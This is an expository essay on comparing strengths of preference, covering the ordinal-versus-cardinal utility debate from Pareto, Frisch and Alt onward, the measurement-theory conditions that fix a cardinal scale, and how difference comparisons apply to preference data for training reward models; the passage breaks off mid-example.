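# Comparing strengths of preference: how such statements extend pairwise preference learning, and the limits of eliciting utilities from comparisons

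## What a choice between two options records, and what it leaves out

A pairwise comparison records which of two options someone prefers. Economists, psychologists and market researchers have long relied on such comparisons, and developers of AI systems now collect them in bulk to train models that score a system's outputs. Comparisons are easy to ask for and usually easy to make, but they don't record how strong the preference is. A person who chooses tea over coffee may barely care or may loathe coffee, and the record is the same in both cases.

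A difference comparison is a statement of the form "I prefer a to b more strongly than I prefer c to d". It gives some of the information about strength of preference that a choice between two options leaves out. Economists argued for decades over whether such statements have any scientific meaning.

A person's answers about pairs of options make up a preference relation, which shows which option in each pair the person prefers, or that they like both equally. Standard theory assumes that the relation covers every pair and that preferences never form a cycle, so someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. With finitely many options, one can then assign each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers, for example by giving each option one point for every option it beats. Any such assignment is a utility function.

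A utility is ordinal if only the order of its numbers has meaning, so any change that keeps the order loses no information. With a cardinal utility, the differences between the numbers can also be compared. The only changes that lose no information are then positive affine transformations, which multiply every number by the same positive number and add the same constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one example. The zero and the unit both change, but if Tuesday warmed up more than Wednesday in Celsius, it also did in Fahrenheit. Strength of preference, meaning how much someone prefers one option to another, corresponds to a difference between two utilities, so it makes full sense only on a cardinal scale.

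### Four flats and two sets of numbers

Suppose someone looking for a place to live ranks four flats, a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Here are two utility functions they might have.

| Flat | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 |
| b | 7 | 9 |
| c | 6 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 |

The two columns imply the same choice in all six pairs of the four options, but they describe quite different people. In the left column, b and c are close together and d is terrible. In the right column, a and b are both excellent, and c is hardly better than d. No positive affine transformation turns one column into the other. The values for a and d are the same in both columns, so the multiplier would have to be one and the constant zero, but the values for b and c differ.

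Data identify a quantity if, given the stated assumptions, they fix it up to changes that do not matter. The six answers identify the order of the flats. They leave the middle of the scale almost entirely free: with a at 10 and d at 0, flats b and c can sit anywhere in between, so long as b stays above c. Asking the same six questions a thousand more times does not help if the person always answers the same way. (People who waver are another matter, since how often they waver may carry information about size.)

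A ranking settles some comparisons of gaps. The gap between a and d must be larger than the gap between a and c, whatever the numbers, because the first contains the second. Four ranked options have six gaps between them, which makes fifteen pairs of gaps to compare, and in nine of those pairs one gap contains the other. So the claim that differences mean nothing under ordinal utility is a little too strong. The ranking leaves the other six comparisons open, and the two columns give opposite answers on three of them. For example, a's lead over b is larger than b's lead over c in the left column (3 against 1) but smaller in the right column (1 against 8).

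Declaring the left column the natural one does not justify its gaps either. Squaring its numbers gives 100, 49, 36 and 0, which preserves the ranking. But the lead of c over d, which was twice the lead of a over b before squaring, is now smaller, at 36 against 51.

### Where the size matters

The difference between the two columns doesn't matter to someone who will simply pick one flat from a list, but it can matter when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the person can either sign for c today or hold out for a, with an even chance of ending up in d instead. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The gamble between a and d is worth 5 in both columns. Flat c is worth 6 in the left column, so the person should sign, and 1 in the right column, so the person should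 gamble, even though both columns fit the same six answers.

Underneath that reversal is a comparison of gaps. Taking c for certain beats the toss exactly when c's lead over d is larger than a's lead over c: 6 against 4 on the left, 1 against 9 on the right. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, describe the general version. Take an event that the person considers as likely as not. One gamble pays x if it happens and w if it does not; the other pays z or y. The person should choose the gamble on z and y if and only if z's lead over w is larger than x's lead over y. The flat-hunter's problem is the special case in which y and z are both c. (Whether the gaps that gambles bring out are the gaps people have in mind when they talk about strength is a separate dispute.)

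The size of a preference also matters when no chance is involved, if one decision covers several cases. Suppose a relocation firm offers the same client either flat a this year and flat c next year, or flat b in both years. If utilities add across years, a and then c is better by 16 to 14 with the numbers in the left column, but b twice is better by 18 to 11 with those in the right column. The ranking shows only that a and then c is better than b twice in the first year and worse in the second.

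Comparing preferences across people requires still more information. Suppose Ann prefers b to c, Ben prefers c to b, and they must share one option. Ann's preference has size 1 in the left column and 8 in the right, and Ben's has size 4 on his own scale. Subtracting one size from the other can't settle which option to choose, because the unit of Ben's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all his utilities by ten is a positive affine transformation, so it changes none of his answers, including those about differences, but it turns his 4 into 40. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires a common unit as well as a cardinal scale for each person. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, counts this double requirement among the major difficulties of the utilitarian criterion.

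The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch doubted that anyone could define the common unit objectively. In *Sur un problème d'économie pure* (1926), he compared the problem to colour vision. People who are not colour-blind agree on when to use the words "red" and "green", but person A may associate "red" with the state that person B associates with "green", and no objective fact rules this out.

### The dispute over utility differences

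The historian Ivan Moscati disputes the account, common in popular histories, that economists started with cardinal utility and later abandoned it. The founders of utility theory in the 1870s, Jevons, Menger and Walras, looked for a unit of utility and for ratios between utilities. According to Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, they were not concerned with ranking differences between utilities, and so were not cardinalists in the present sense. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* (Moscati 2012) traces that sense to a later discussion begun by Vilfredo Pareto, whom the standard account credits with making utility ordinal.

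Pareto and his successors found that the theory of consumer demand doesn't need amounts of utility. A consumer's ranking of baskets of goods is enough to derive the parts of the old law of demand that economists wanted to keep. By the 1930s this finding had become a rule against using such amounts at all. The British economist John Hicks wanted to remove every concept that depended on "quantitative utility" from the theory. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, split this doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only put options in order, and choices only give an observer information about that order.

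Separating the claims is useful because people tend to confuse them. Utility differences can be meaningful even if utility is only a way of representing preferences. If a person's preferences include judgments such as preferring hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than tea to herbal tea, then a function that only represents those preferences will have meaningful differences. The further claim that preference is nothing but ranking rules them out. Baccelli and Mongin find that the Paretians never stated this claim explicitly, so it is unclear whether they would have defended it as a truth about the word "preference" or as a convenient restriction on the theory.

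In his *Manual* of 1909, Pareto accepted that a consumer facing four baskets of goods can know which change brings more satisfaction, from x to w or from z to y. He then set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science.

Working in Paris in 1923, Frisch imagined a person who holds some stock of goods and may receive an addition to it. Some of his axioms compare additions to the same stock. These comparisons show the rate at which the person would trade one good for another with that stock, which is enough for most of the theory of exchange, but they give only the direction of marginal utility (the extra utility from a little more of each good). To get its size, Frisch added axioms that compare an addition to one stock with an addition to a different stock. Only the unit then remains arbitrary for a given person. Bjerkholt and Dupont, in *Ragnar Frisch's Axiomatic Approach in Econometrics*,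 think this may have been the first axiomatic treatment of consumer behaviour, but Baccelli and Mongin call it a formalization without a proper axiomatization. Few people read Frisch's work at the time because it appeared in an obscure Norwegian mathematical series.

The open debate began when Oskar Lange came across Pareto's passage and argued, in 1934, that a person who can compare such transitions has a cardinal utility function. His sketch of a proof was faulty. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt supplied a sound theorem. He started from an ordering of pairs of options rather than of single options, and derived the utility scale from axioms on that ordering. Moscati puts the height of the debate between 1934 and 1938. According to Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, economists did not at first use the word "cardinal" for the kind of utility that is now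 called that.

Roy Allen, Hicks's collaborator, objected in 1935 to the assumption that people can order increments of preference. He wrote that it "cannot be expressed in terms of the individual's acts of choice" and that only introspection, or asking others about theirs, could support it. Even some ordinalists found the introspective evidence hard to dismiss. *III. Utility Theory*, a Mises Institute essay defending ordinalism, recounts that Lionel Robbins, while defending the doctrine himself, admitted that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings.

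Allen's objection holds against choices between single options, as the four flats show, but it is much weaker against the kind of question Frisch had already proposed. Frisch's person knows that they will hold stock x on one occasion and stock y on another, and chooses which occasion will bring an addition. This choice compares two improvements, provided we assume that what happens on one occasion does not alter the value of what happens on the other. Suppes and Winet need a similar assumption for their proposed experiment, in which a housewife may trade a toaster for a waffle iron, or a waxer for a blender. Her decision compares two utility differences if the appliances neither complement nor compete with one another. The ordinalists therefore went too far if they meant that no choice could reveal more than a choice between single options does.

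### Perfect answers and real answers

Frisch meant his questions as a thought experiment, not as a plan for a survey. In lectures at Yale in 1930, which Bjerkholt and Dupont quote from his unpublished notes, he called them "fictitious interrogation experiments". He likened them to the light signals in the theory of relativity, which only have to be possible in principle. He also stressed that the theorist questions a typical individual, who is assumed to obey the axioms, whereas an actual interviewer questions a real person, who may not.

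That leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. The mathematical question is what a person's answers would identify if they answered every question of a certain kind without error or contradiction. Pairwise comparisons among the flats would identify only the order. The empirical question is how people actually answer when asked. Objections to utility differences often concern one of these questions but are quoted as if they concerned the other. Allen's objection was about which data could bear on differences at all, so it would stand even if people judged flawlessly. Pareto doubted how precisely people can judge differences, and no theorem of Alt's could settle that.

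A person's answer can be ambiguous even before we ask how strongly they prefer an option. Frisch gave the example of a passionate smoker who may have either fifty good Havana cigars or a carload of California peaches. If he may sell what he receives, he takes the peaches and buys cigars with the proceeds; if he has to consume it himself, he probably takes the cigars. An interviewer who doesn't state the condition won't know which preference they have recorded.

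Difference comparisons introduce new ways for answers to conflict. The flat-hunter might report that a beats b by more than b beats c, that b beats c by more than c beats d, and that c beats d by more than a beats b. Each statement is sensible alone and fits the ranking, but no utility function satisfies all three. Only interviews can show how often people give such circular answers.

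## Kinds of statements about strength of preference

The flat-hunter's three circular statements were all difference comparisons, but people also express strength of preference in other ways, such as calling one option much better than another or saying that one preference is twice as strong as another. Each kind of statement restricts the utilities differently and requires a different assumption about the speaker.

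Here u(a) is the utility of flat a. The table gives an example of most kinds of statement and shows whether each example holds under the two sets of utilities used so far for a, b, c and d. The numbers in brackets are the gap sizes.

| Kind | Example | In utilities | 10, 7, 6, 0 | 10, 9, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference comparison, shared option | I prefer a to b more strongly than b to c | u(a) − u(b) > u(b) − u(c) | true (3, 1) | false (1, 8) |
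| Difference comparison, four options | I prefer c to d more strongly than a to b | u(c) − u(d) > u(a) − u(b) | true (6, 3) | false (1, 1) |
| Threshold | a is noticeably better than b | u(a) − u(b) > t | true if t is 2 | false if t is 2 |
| Grade | c is much better than d | u(c) − u(d) > T, with T above t | true if T is 5 | false if T is 5 |
| Equal differences | I prefer a to b exactly as strongly as c to d | u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d) | false (3, 6) | true (1, 1) |
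| Ratio | I prefer c to d twice as strongly as a to b | u(c) − u(d) = 2 × [u(a) − u(b)] | true (6, 3) | false (1, 1) |

A plot of b against c, with a fixed at 10 and d at 0, shows how much a statement rules out. The values that fit the ranking fill a triangle. A difference comparison rules out everything on one side of a straight line across the triangle. Each of the two comparisons in the table rules out exactly half the area, and together they leave a sixth.

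### Which of two preferences is stronger

Difference comparisons come up in ordinary decisions. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, gives the example of a parent who prefers School A to School B more than School C to School D. He also lists evidence from which an observer might infer the same inequality without asking, such as how much people will pay, how fast they choose or how far they will travel. Each inference requires its own assumption about how the behaviour relates to strength of preference.

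When the two preferences share an option, comparing their strengths tells us something beyond the ranking only if that option is the worse one in one pair and the better one in the other. In the first row of the table, b is shared in this way, and the statement puts b less than halfway up from c to a. If the shared option is the better one in both pairs, or the worse one in both, its utility cancels. For example, "I prefer a to c more strongly than I prefer a to b" reduces to u(b) > u(c), which we already know from the ranking.

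With four distinct options, rearranging the terms gives two other readings. The second row of the table is equivalent to u(b) + u(c) > u(a) + u(d), which compares the two middling flats together with the best and worst together. Suppes and Winet read their housewife's trades this way. If she chooses to trade the toaster for the waffle iron, she prefers the waffle iron and the waxer to the toaster and the blender. The row is also equivalent to u(b) − u(d) > u(a) − u(c), so "I prefer b to d more strongly than a to c" is the same statement. The ranking of the four flats left six comparisons of gaps open, but these two are equivalent, so only five are distinct.

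That last equivalence depends on gaps adding up, meaning that the gap from a to c equals the gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c. Gerasimou doesn't think felt strengths have to add up this way. In his model, each pair of options gets its own number. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, their preference for a over c must be at least as strong as each of the other two, but it need not equal their sum. Such a person could report that their preference for c over d is stronger than for a over b, and that their preference for a over c is stronger than for b over d. No utility function satisfies both reports. Writing a difference comparison as an inequality between utilities therefore assumes that the person's strengths of preference add up, and according to Gerasimou, all earlier models of preference intensity assumed this.

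The wording should also make clear whether the direction of a difference matters. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, describe a listener who judges whether two sounds differ in pitch by no more than two other sounds do. Suppes and Winet's axioms also compare preferences by distance, so swapping the two options within a pair changes nothing. Someone who tells us only that c and d are further apart than a and b hasn't told us which flat in each pair they prefer. We need those rankings too before we can write the statement as a single linear inequality, one that only adds up multiples of utilities.

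### Comparisons across contexts

The two preferences need not belong to the same decision. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, work with preferences between a language model's answers to a prompt, the text that a user gives it. They ask which of two such preferences is stronger, and the two may concern different prompts. The flat-hunter might likewise say "I would prefer a to b when working from home more strongly than I would prefer c to d when commuting". In utilities:

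u(a, at home) − u(b, at home) > u(c, commuting) − u(d, commuting)

Adding 100 to every at-home utility doesn't change whether the statement is true, because the 100 cancels within the first pair. So statements like this can't show whether living in a and working from home is better than living in c and commuting. Likewise, comparisons of strength across prompts can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. Doubling every at-home utility can change whether the statement is true, so it presupposes a common unit across the two contexts, though not a common zero.

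A common unit is easier to accept within one person than between two, but even within one person it can't be taken for granted. Suppose an annotator has to compare how much better a funny limerick is than a dull one with how much better a correct dose of medicine is than a wrong one. The limericks may be further apart in the quality of the writing, but the doses are further apart in what might happen to the reader, so the annotator has to be told which standard to use. Chittepu and colleagues did not face this problem in their first experiments, because they computed the labels from scores that language models had already given to the answers, and those scores put every prompt on one scale.

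### Thresholds and grades

Someone who says a is noticeably better than b is comparing the gap between the two with their own standard instead of with another gap. We usually don't know how large that standard is, so it appears in the table as t. A single threshold statement adds no information beyond the ranking of a over b, because t might be tiny. Two statements on opposite sides of the threshold together imply a difference comparison. If a is noticeably better than b, and b is better than c but not noticeably, then the gap between a and b is larger than t and the gap between b and c is not, so the first gap is larger than the second.

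An interviewer who accepts "about the same" as an answer collects threshold statements too. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) considers annotators who would call some pairs of answers ties but have to pick a winner every time. A forced choice between near-equals then looks the same in the data as a clear preference. The paper argues that a reward model (a learned function that scores a system's outputs) trained on such data will measure strengths of preference with considerable error. This argument assumes that the annotators' real answers follow the paper's model of ties.

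Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" work like several thresholds at once. Suppose the flat-hunter calls a gap slight up to 2 points, clear from there up to 5, and large above that. With the utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0, b is slightly better than c, a is clearly better than both, and all three are much better than d. Whenever two gaps have different grades, we know which is larger. When they have the same grade, we can still tell from the ranking in this example, because one gap contains the other. Six graded answers therefore settle all fifteen comparisons of gaps. With the utilities 10, 9, 1 and 0, the graded answers settle every question except whether a over b is stronger than c over d, and those two gaps are equal.

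That works only if the boundaries between the labels stay fixed. Suppose the flat-hunter starts out generous and says that a is much better than c when its lead is 4 points. Later, after visiting some terrible flats, they say that c is only clearly better than d, though the lead is 6. We would then wrongly infer that the first preference is stronger, and we could not detect the error from the two answers.

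A difference comparison avoids this problem because the person weighs both gaps at the same time. This is the main reason Chittepu and colleagues give for using it. They point out that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still score the answers inconsistently, and they cite studies in which relative judgments about options were more reliable than ratings. They extend this finding from comparing options to comparing preferences. That is plausible, but their experiments did not test it on people, since the labels came from existing scores or from GPT-4.1-mini, a language model. MACBETH, the decision-analysis method they cite as a precedent, is closer to grading because it builds its scale from verbal judgments of how much more attractive one option is than another.

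They also describe comparisons between preferences as richer in information than ratings. This is true in the long run, because two gaps with the same grade stay tied however often we ask for the grade, whereas asking which gap is larger can separate them. A single comparison is not more informative than a single rating, though, since a choice among three grades can distinguish more cases than a choice between two answers.

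### Equal gaps and ratios

A statement that two gaps are exactly equal leaves only a line in the triangle, whereas an ordinary difference comparison leaves an area. The statement of equality is therefore far more informative, but it also requires far more precision. People who say that two preferences are equally strong may mean only that they can't tell which is stronger. In that case, the two gaps differ by less than some threshold, and the statement leaves a strip around the line. When GPT-4.1-mini judged two preferences to be tied, Chittepu and colleagues left the pair out of their training data, which avoids the problem but discards any information the tie provided.

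An option m is the midpoint between a and d if u(a) − u(m) = u(m) − u(d), which is a special case of equal differences. On our scale the midpoint has a utility of 5, and no flat has that value in either column. The interviewer can try to create one by asking how far the rent on d would have to fall for d to be halfway between its current position and a. Suppes and Winet assume that there is a midpoint between any two options. They found this more reasonable than assuming, say, that there is always an option one seventh of the way along, because psychologists were already using laboratory equipment to have people pick the tone halfway between two others.

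Midpoints also show what "twice as strongly" could mean. If m lies between c and d, and the gaps from c to m and from m to d each equal the gap from a to b, then c is preferred to d twice as strongly as a is preferred to b. Suppes and Winet define multiples of a gap this way, by counting equal gaps laid end to end. So, when the intermediate options exist, making a ratio statement requires only the ability to recognise equal differences.

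With only four flats there may be no intermediate option, and then a ratio statement gives information that comparisons of gaps can't. A third set of utilities, 13, 8, 7 and 0, has its six gaps in the same order as 10, 7, 6 and 0, so people with these two utility functions would give identical answers to all fifteen comparisons. Yet c's lead over d is twice a's lead over b for the person with utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0, and 1.4 times for the other.

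"Twice as strongly" is easy to confuse with "twice as good", which compares the utilities themselves instead of the differences between them. Utilities of 6 and 3 have a ratio of two, but a cardinal scale allows adding 10 to both, which gives 16 and 13, and the ratio is no longer two. A speaker can avoid this problem by naming a baseline. "Compared with d, a is twice as good as c" compares the utility difference between a and d with the difference between c and d, and the ratio of those differences stays the same when 10 is added to every utility. Whether people distinguish differences from ratios when they answer is an empirical question.

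Gerasimou objects to the precision this involves. On a cardinal scale, whenever someone prefers a to b and c to d, one preference is exactly r times as strong as the other for some number r, as though people perceived gaps as accurately as a professional thermometer measures temperature. He is surely right that nobody can report r to two decimal places. But a scale can have exact ratios even if the person can't report them, and the person can often say something looser, such as "at least twice as strongly". That statement is a linear inequality, so it leaves an area of possible utilities, whereas an exact ratio would leave only a line.

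All these kinds of statements require that the gaps between options can be ordered by size. Ratios also require that one gap can be measured as a multiple of another, while grades such as "much better" require that the boundaries between grades stay steady. A person may meet either of these further requirements without the other, so the kinds can't all be ranked from least to most demanding. For example, someone may use "much better" with perfect consistency but have no idea whether one preference is twice as strong as another.

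### Differences between differences

If people can compare options, and then compare their preferences between options, they might also compare the differences between those preferences. Such a third-order statement is hard even to phrase. For example: "The amount by which my preference for c over d exceeds my preference for a over b is larger than the amount by which my preference for a over b exceeds my preference for b over c." In utilities:

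[u(c) − u(d)] − [u(a) − u(b)] > [u(a) − u(b)] − [u(b) − u(c)]

The inequality is still linear. Collecting terms gives u(b) − u(d) > 2 × [u(a) − u(b)], which means that the preference for b over d is more than twice as strong as the preference for a over b.

The statement is true for the utilities 10, 7, 6 and 0, where the two amounts are 3 and 2, but false for 13, 8, 7 and 0, where they are 2 and 4. No comparison of gaps could distinguish these two utility functions, so a third-order statement can add information when the set of options is finite. Fourth-order and higher statements are also possible, and every order gives linear inequalities in the same utilities.

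Comparing differences between differences adds no new information once we know the utilities up to a positive affine transformation, because we can then calculate all of these second-level differences up to the same positive factor and so know their order. *Determinateness of the Utility Function* (Basu, 1982) examines when the ability to compare utility differences is enough to make utility cardinal. It is enough if utility is continuous and the options form a connected space, which roughly means that there are no breaks between them, as with all possible amounts of money. Four separate flats do not meet this condition, and without it the ability to compare differences is not always enough.

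When the utilities fill a whole interval, the cardinal utility model implies that questions about higher-order differences have correct answers, which an analyst could work out from a person's answers to simpler questions. It doesn't imply that the person could produce those answers unaided, just as someone who can add may not know the total of a long column at a glance. Gerasimou takes the model to imply that anyone who can compare gaps can also compare differences of every higher order. He objects, crediting the point to Basu, that this is absurd as a description of people.

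### Preferences about one's own preferences

Chittepu and colleagues write a difference comparison as (A ≻ B) ≻ (C ≻ D), meaning that the gap in reward between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D. Calling this a "preference over preferences" can also cause confusion with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a "second-order desire", a desire about which desires to have. For example, an unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stop wanting it. Because the notation uses the same symbol inside and outside the brackets, a reader could take it to mean that someone would rather have the first preference than the second.

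Suppose the flat-hunter prefers a to b mainly because a is on a fashionable street, and wishes they didn't care about fashion. A difference comparison concerns the size of u(a) − u(b), where a and b are flats. The wish concerns two states of the flat-hunter, caring about fashion and not caring, so we would need utilities for those states to represent it. No amount of questioning about the strength of preferences between flats would reveal the wish, because how strong a preference is doesn't determine whether someone is glad to have it.

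### How many questions there are

With n options there are P = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. These form P(P − 1)/2 pairs of pairs, and each gives one difference comparison to ask about.

| Options | Pairs | Pairs of pairs | Different questions that the ranking leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 990 | 330 |
| 20 | 190 | 17,955 | 5,985 |

The last column is exactly a third of the one before it if the ranking has no ties and gaps add up. Any three options give three pairs of pairs, and the ranking settles two of them, leaving one open. Any four options give three more pairs of pairs in which no option appears twice. The ranking settles one of those, and the other two are equivalent, so they count as one.

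At ten seconds a question, the 330 questions would take 55 minutes and the 5,985 would take more than sixteen hours. Nobody has to ask all of them, because some answers imply others. One can sort the 45 gaps among ten options by inserting each new gap into a growing sorted list, comparing it first with the middle gap, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 207 answers if the person's answers are consistent. Asking third-order questions is impractical, since the 990 pairs of pairs make 489,555 of them.

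A large collection of preferences makes too many pairs to judge them all. In one experiment, Chittepu and colleagues started with 5,000 preferences, which make 12,497,500 pairs, and had the language model judge a random sample containing about twice as many pairs as there were preferences. In another test, they varied that multiple and found that performance got worse beyond a certain point.

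## How statements about differences fix a utility scale

Someone who could compare every pair of gaps without error, like the person Frisch imagined, could put all the gaps in order of size. Whether we can turn that order into utilities, and how much freedom we have in choosing the numbers, depends on whether the person's comparisons are consistent and how many options there are. With enough options, comparisons of gaps fix the utilities except for the zero and the unit, but with only four flats they leave quite a lot more freedom.

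We write xy ≿ zw if the preference for x over y is at least as strong as the preference for z over w, xy ≻ zw if it is stronger, and xy ~ zw if the two are equally strong. If a is better than b, then ab is the gain from moving from b to a, ba is the loss from moving back, and bb is no change. Since someone prefers a to b exactly when ab ≻ bb, ordering the pairs in this way also ranks the options.

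### Five conditions on the order

The order has to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two gaps, xy ≿ zw or zw ≿ xy (or both, if they are equal). It rules out the natural answer "I can't tell which is stronger". Orders that allow this answer are incomplete and need a separate theory. Transitivity means that if xy ≿ zw and zw ≿ st, then xy ≿ st. It rules out the circle of three statements that the flat-hunter might have made.

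Reversal links gains to losses: if xy ≿ zw, then wz ≿ yx. If the flat-hunter would gain more by moving from b to a than from d to c, then moving back from a to b must be a bigger loss than moving back from c to d. Someone who would be more pleased by the move from b to a than by the move from d to c, but would mind losing c for d more than losing a for b, breaks the condition. Suppes and Winet don't need to assume reversal, because their gaps have no direction. But they have to assume the ranking separately, since the gaps alone would fit the scale equally well if it were turned upside down.

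Concatenation is the condition that lets gaps add up: if xy ≿ x′y′ and yz ≿ y′z′, then xz ≿ x′z′. For the flats, if ab ≿ bc and bc ≿ cd, then ac ≿ bd. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, compares the condition to laying rigid rods end to end. If each of two rods is at least as long as its counterpart, the two together are at least as long as their counterparts together. Concatenation therefore rules out two larger steps making a smaller total, which Gerasimou's model allows because felt strengths in it need not add up.

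Solvability is a condition on which options are available, not on the person's judgment. If wz ≻ xy ≻ vz, then some option t must satisfy tz ~ xy. That is, if x's lead over y is smaller than w's lead over z but larger than v's lead over z, some option must be better than z by exactly as much as x is better than y. The four flats, with utilities of 10, 7, 6 and 0, fail this condition. Flat b leads c by 1 point and c leads d by 6, so solvability requires a flat exactly 1 point better than d, but none of the four is.

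The last condition, the Archimedean one, concerns series of options in which each is better than the one before by the same amount. Such a series can't go on forever and still stay below some fixed option. This rules out giving one good infinite priority over another. Suppose someone would never accept any extra damp in exchange for extra space, however much space they got, and that every extra square metre is worth the same to them. In an endless series of damp flats, each a square metre larger than the last, no flat is as good as one small dry flat, so the utility of the dry flat would have to exceed every number. *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (Pivato 2012) generalises this example to several goods, each infinitely more important than the next. Someone with such priorities can meet all the other conditions and still have no utility function in the ordinary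 sense. Pivato therefore allows utilities that are lists of numbers, compared the way a dictionary orders words.

An interviewer can find that someone violates transitivity, reversal or concatenation from a handful of answers. No finite interview can refute the Archimedean condition, which concerns infinite series. If the supply of options is unlimited, no finite interview can refute solvability either, because the missing option might not have come up yet.

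### The uniqueness theorem

If an order of gaps meets all five conditions, there is a utility function u such that

xy ≿ zw exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w).

Any other function v that represents the same order is a positive affine transformation of u, v(x) = αu(x) + β, so the utility is cardinal. Conversely, if such a utility function exists, the order must meet every condition of the theorem except solvability.

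Several people proved versions of this theorem, starting from different conditions. Alt proved the first in 1936. Hosoya (2021), in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory*, finds that some of Alt's axioms follow from others and so weren't needed. Suppes and Winet believed in 1955 that no adequate axiomatization of utility differences existed yet. Their references don't include Alt, whose paper was in German and did not appear in English until 1971. They used eleven axioms, including the one about midpoints. In his 1958 version, Gérard Debreu inferred the order of strengths from a person's choice probabilities. The five conditions above are close to those that Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky used in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, found simpler and more general conditions,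 from which the earlier derivations of cardinal utility follow as corollaries.

Hosoya's own version shows how much work a rich set of options can do. The options must form a space in which a continuous path leads from any one to any other, as with all possible amounts of bread and wine. Given a complete and transitive order of gaps, three conditions are then enough:

- x is at least as good as y exactly when xz ≿ yz, whichever option z we measure from.
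- xy ~ zw exactly when xz ~ yw. Hosoya calls this the crossover axiom.
- The order is continuous, so tiny changes in the options never make a comparison of gaps jump.

Hosoya derives solvability and the Archimedean condition from these three instead of assuming them. Lloyd Shapley proved the same result in 1975 for options that lie along a single line. Hosoya could not establish whether the theorem still holds if the space has no breaks but lacks the continuous paths.

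A cardinal scale gives meaning to claims that ordinal utility can't express. One example is Gossen's first law, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. This has no meaning with ordinal utility, because we can stretch the upper part of the scale until each unit adds more. Hosoya translates the law into a pattern among difference comparisons. For any two baskets x and y, if basket z contains quantities halfway between them, the step from x to z must be worth at least as much as the step from z to y. A person's cardinal utility is concave, meaning its graph never bends upwards, if and only if all their comparisons follow this pattern.

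### Building the scale from equal steps

The proof works much like making a ruler. We pick two options that the person does not value equally, and give the worse one, p, a utility of 0 and the better one, q, a utility of 1. The gap between them is the unit step. If some option is at least a full step better than q, solvability guarantees an option r with rq ~ qp, and we give r a utility of 2. We continue upwards from r, and downwards from p, until no option lies a full step further on.

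The Archimedean condition guarantees that a finite number of equal steps is enough to reach any option x, however good, so x lies between, say, the seventh step and the eighth. Concatenation ensures that any three consecutive steps make up the same gap as any other three, so we can compare gaps between points on the ruler by counting steps.

So far we know the utility of x only to within a whole step. Hosoya's proof halves the step by finding an option m with mp ~ qm and giving it a utility of ½. Such an option must exist if the options have no breaks between them. As we move from p towards q, the gap behind us starts out smaller than the gap ahead and ends up larger, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. (Suppes and Winet assume that the midpoint exists.) Halving again gives quarters, then eighths, and after k rounds the marks on the ruler are 1/2ᵏ apart. If the person values two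 options differently, some round will put a mark between them, so their utilities will differ. The utility of x is the single number that lies inside all of the shrinking intervals around it.

Uniqueness comes out of the same construction. Suppose v is another utility function that represents the same order. It has to assign equal differences to equal gaps, so the mark at i/2ᵏ gets the value v(p) + (i/2ᵏ) × [v(q) − v(p)]. In between the marks, v has no room to do anything else. So for every option,

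v(x) = [v(q) − v(p)] × u(x) + v(p).

The bracketed term is the multiplier α, and v(p) is the constant β. The only free choices were the numbers assigned to p and q.

An interviewer could use the same method to locate flat c for the person whose utilities are 10, 7, 6 and 0. With d at 0 and a at 10, the interviewer adjusts the rent on another flat until the person judges that flat to be halfway between them, at 5. Flat c is better than this midpoint, so it lies between 5 and 10. The next midpoint, at 7.5, is better than c, so c lies between 5 and 7.5. Each round halves the interval, and ten rounds would narrow it to less than a hundredth of a point, if anyone could judge midpoints that finely. The person compares gaps only to find the midpoints, and then makes an ordinary pairwise comparison between c and each midpoint.

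### When there are only a few options

Suppes and Winet admit in a footnote that the six household appliances in their proposed experiment can't satisfy their axioms. The axioms require a midpoint between any two options, then another between that midpoint and each end, and so on, so no finite set of options is enough. They expected that adding more items would bring the experiment closer to the theory, but they did not work out how close.

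Solvability as stated above is a little less demanding. A finite set of options of different value can satisfy it, but only if the options are evenly spaced. Suppose the smallest gap between neighbours is 1 point and another pair of neighbours is 2 points apart. Solvability then requires an option 1 point above the lower option in that pair, but there are no options between neighbours. Baccelli writes that solvability forces the options to be uncountable, like the points on a line, but this is too strong, since four flats with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would satisfy the condition. Real shortlists are rarely evenly spaced, though, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to most finite sets.

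We can still treat each statement as a linear inequality and look for utilities that satisfy all of them. Without the theorem, we have to check whether any such utilities exist and, if so, how widely they vary. We can do both with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

The logician Dana Scott described in 1964 exactly when no solution exists. Each statement xy ≿ zw is equivalent to the inequality u(x) + u(w) ≥ u(y) + u(z). If every option appears equally often on the left and on the right across a list of these inequalities, which may include repeats, the two sides add up to the same total whatever the utilities are. None of the statements on that list can then be a strict "stronger than". If no list violates this requirement, called Scott's cancellation condition, a utility function that satisfies all the statements exists.

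For example, suppose the flat-hunter makes these two statements:

- My preference for a over b is stronger than for c over d: u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d)
- My preference for b over d is stronger than for a over c: u(b) − u(d) > u(a) − u(c)

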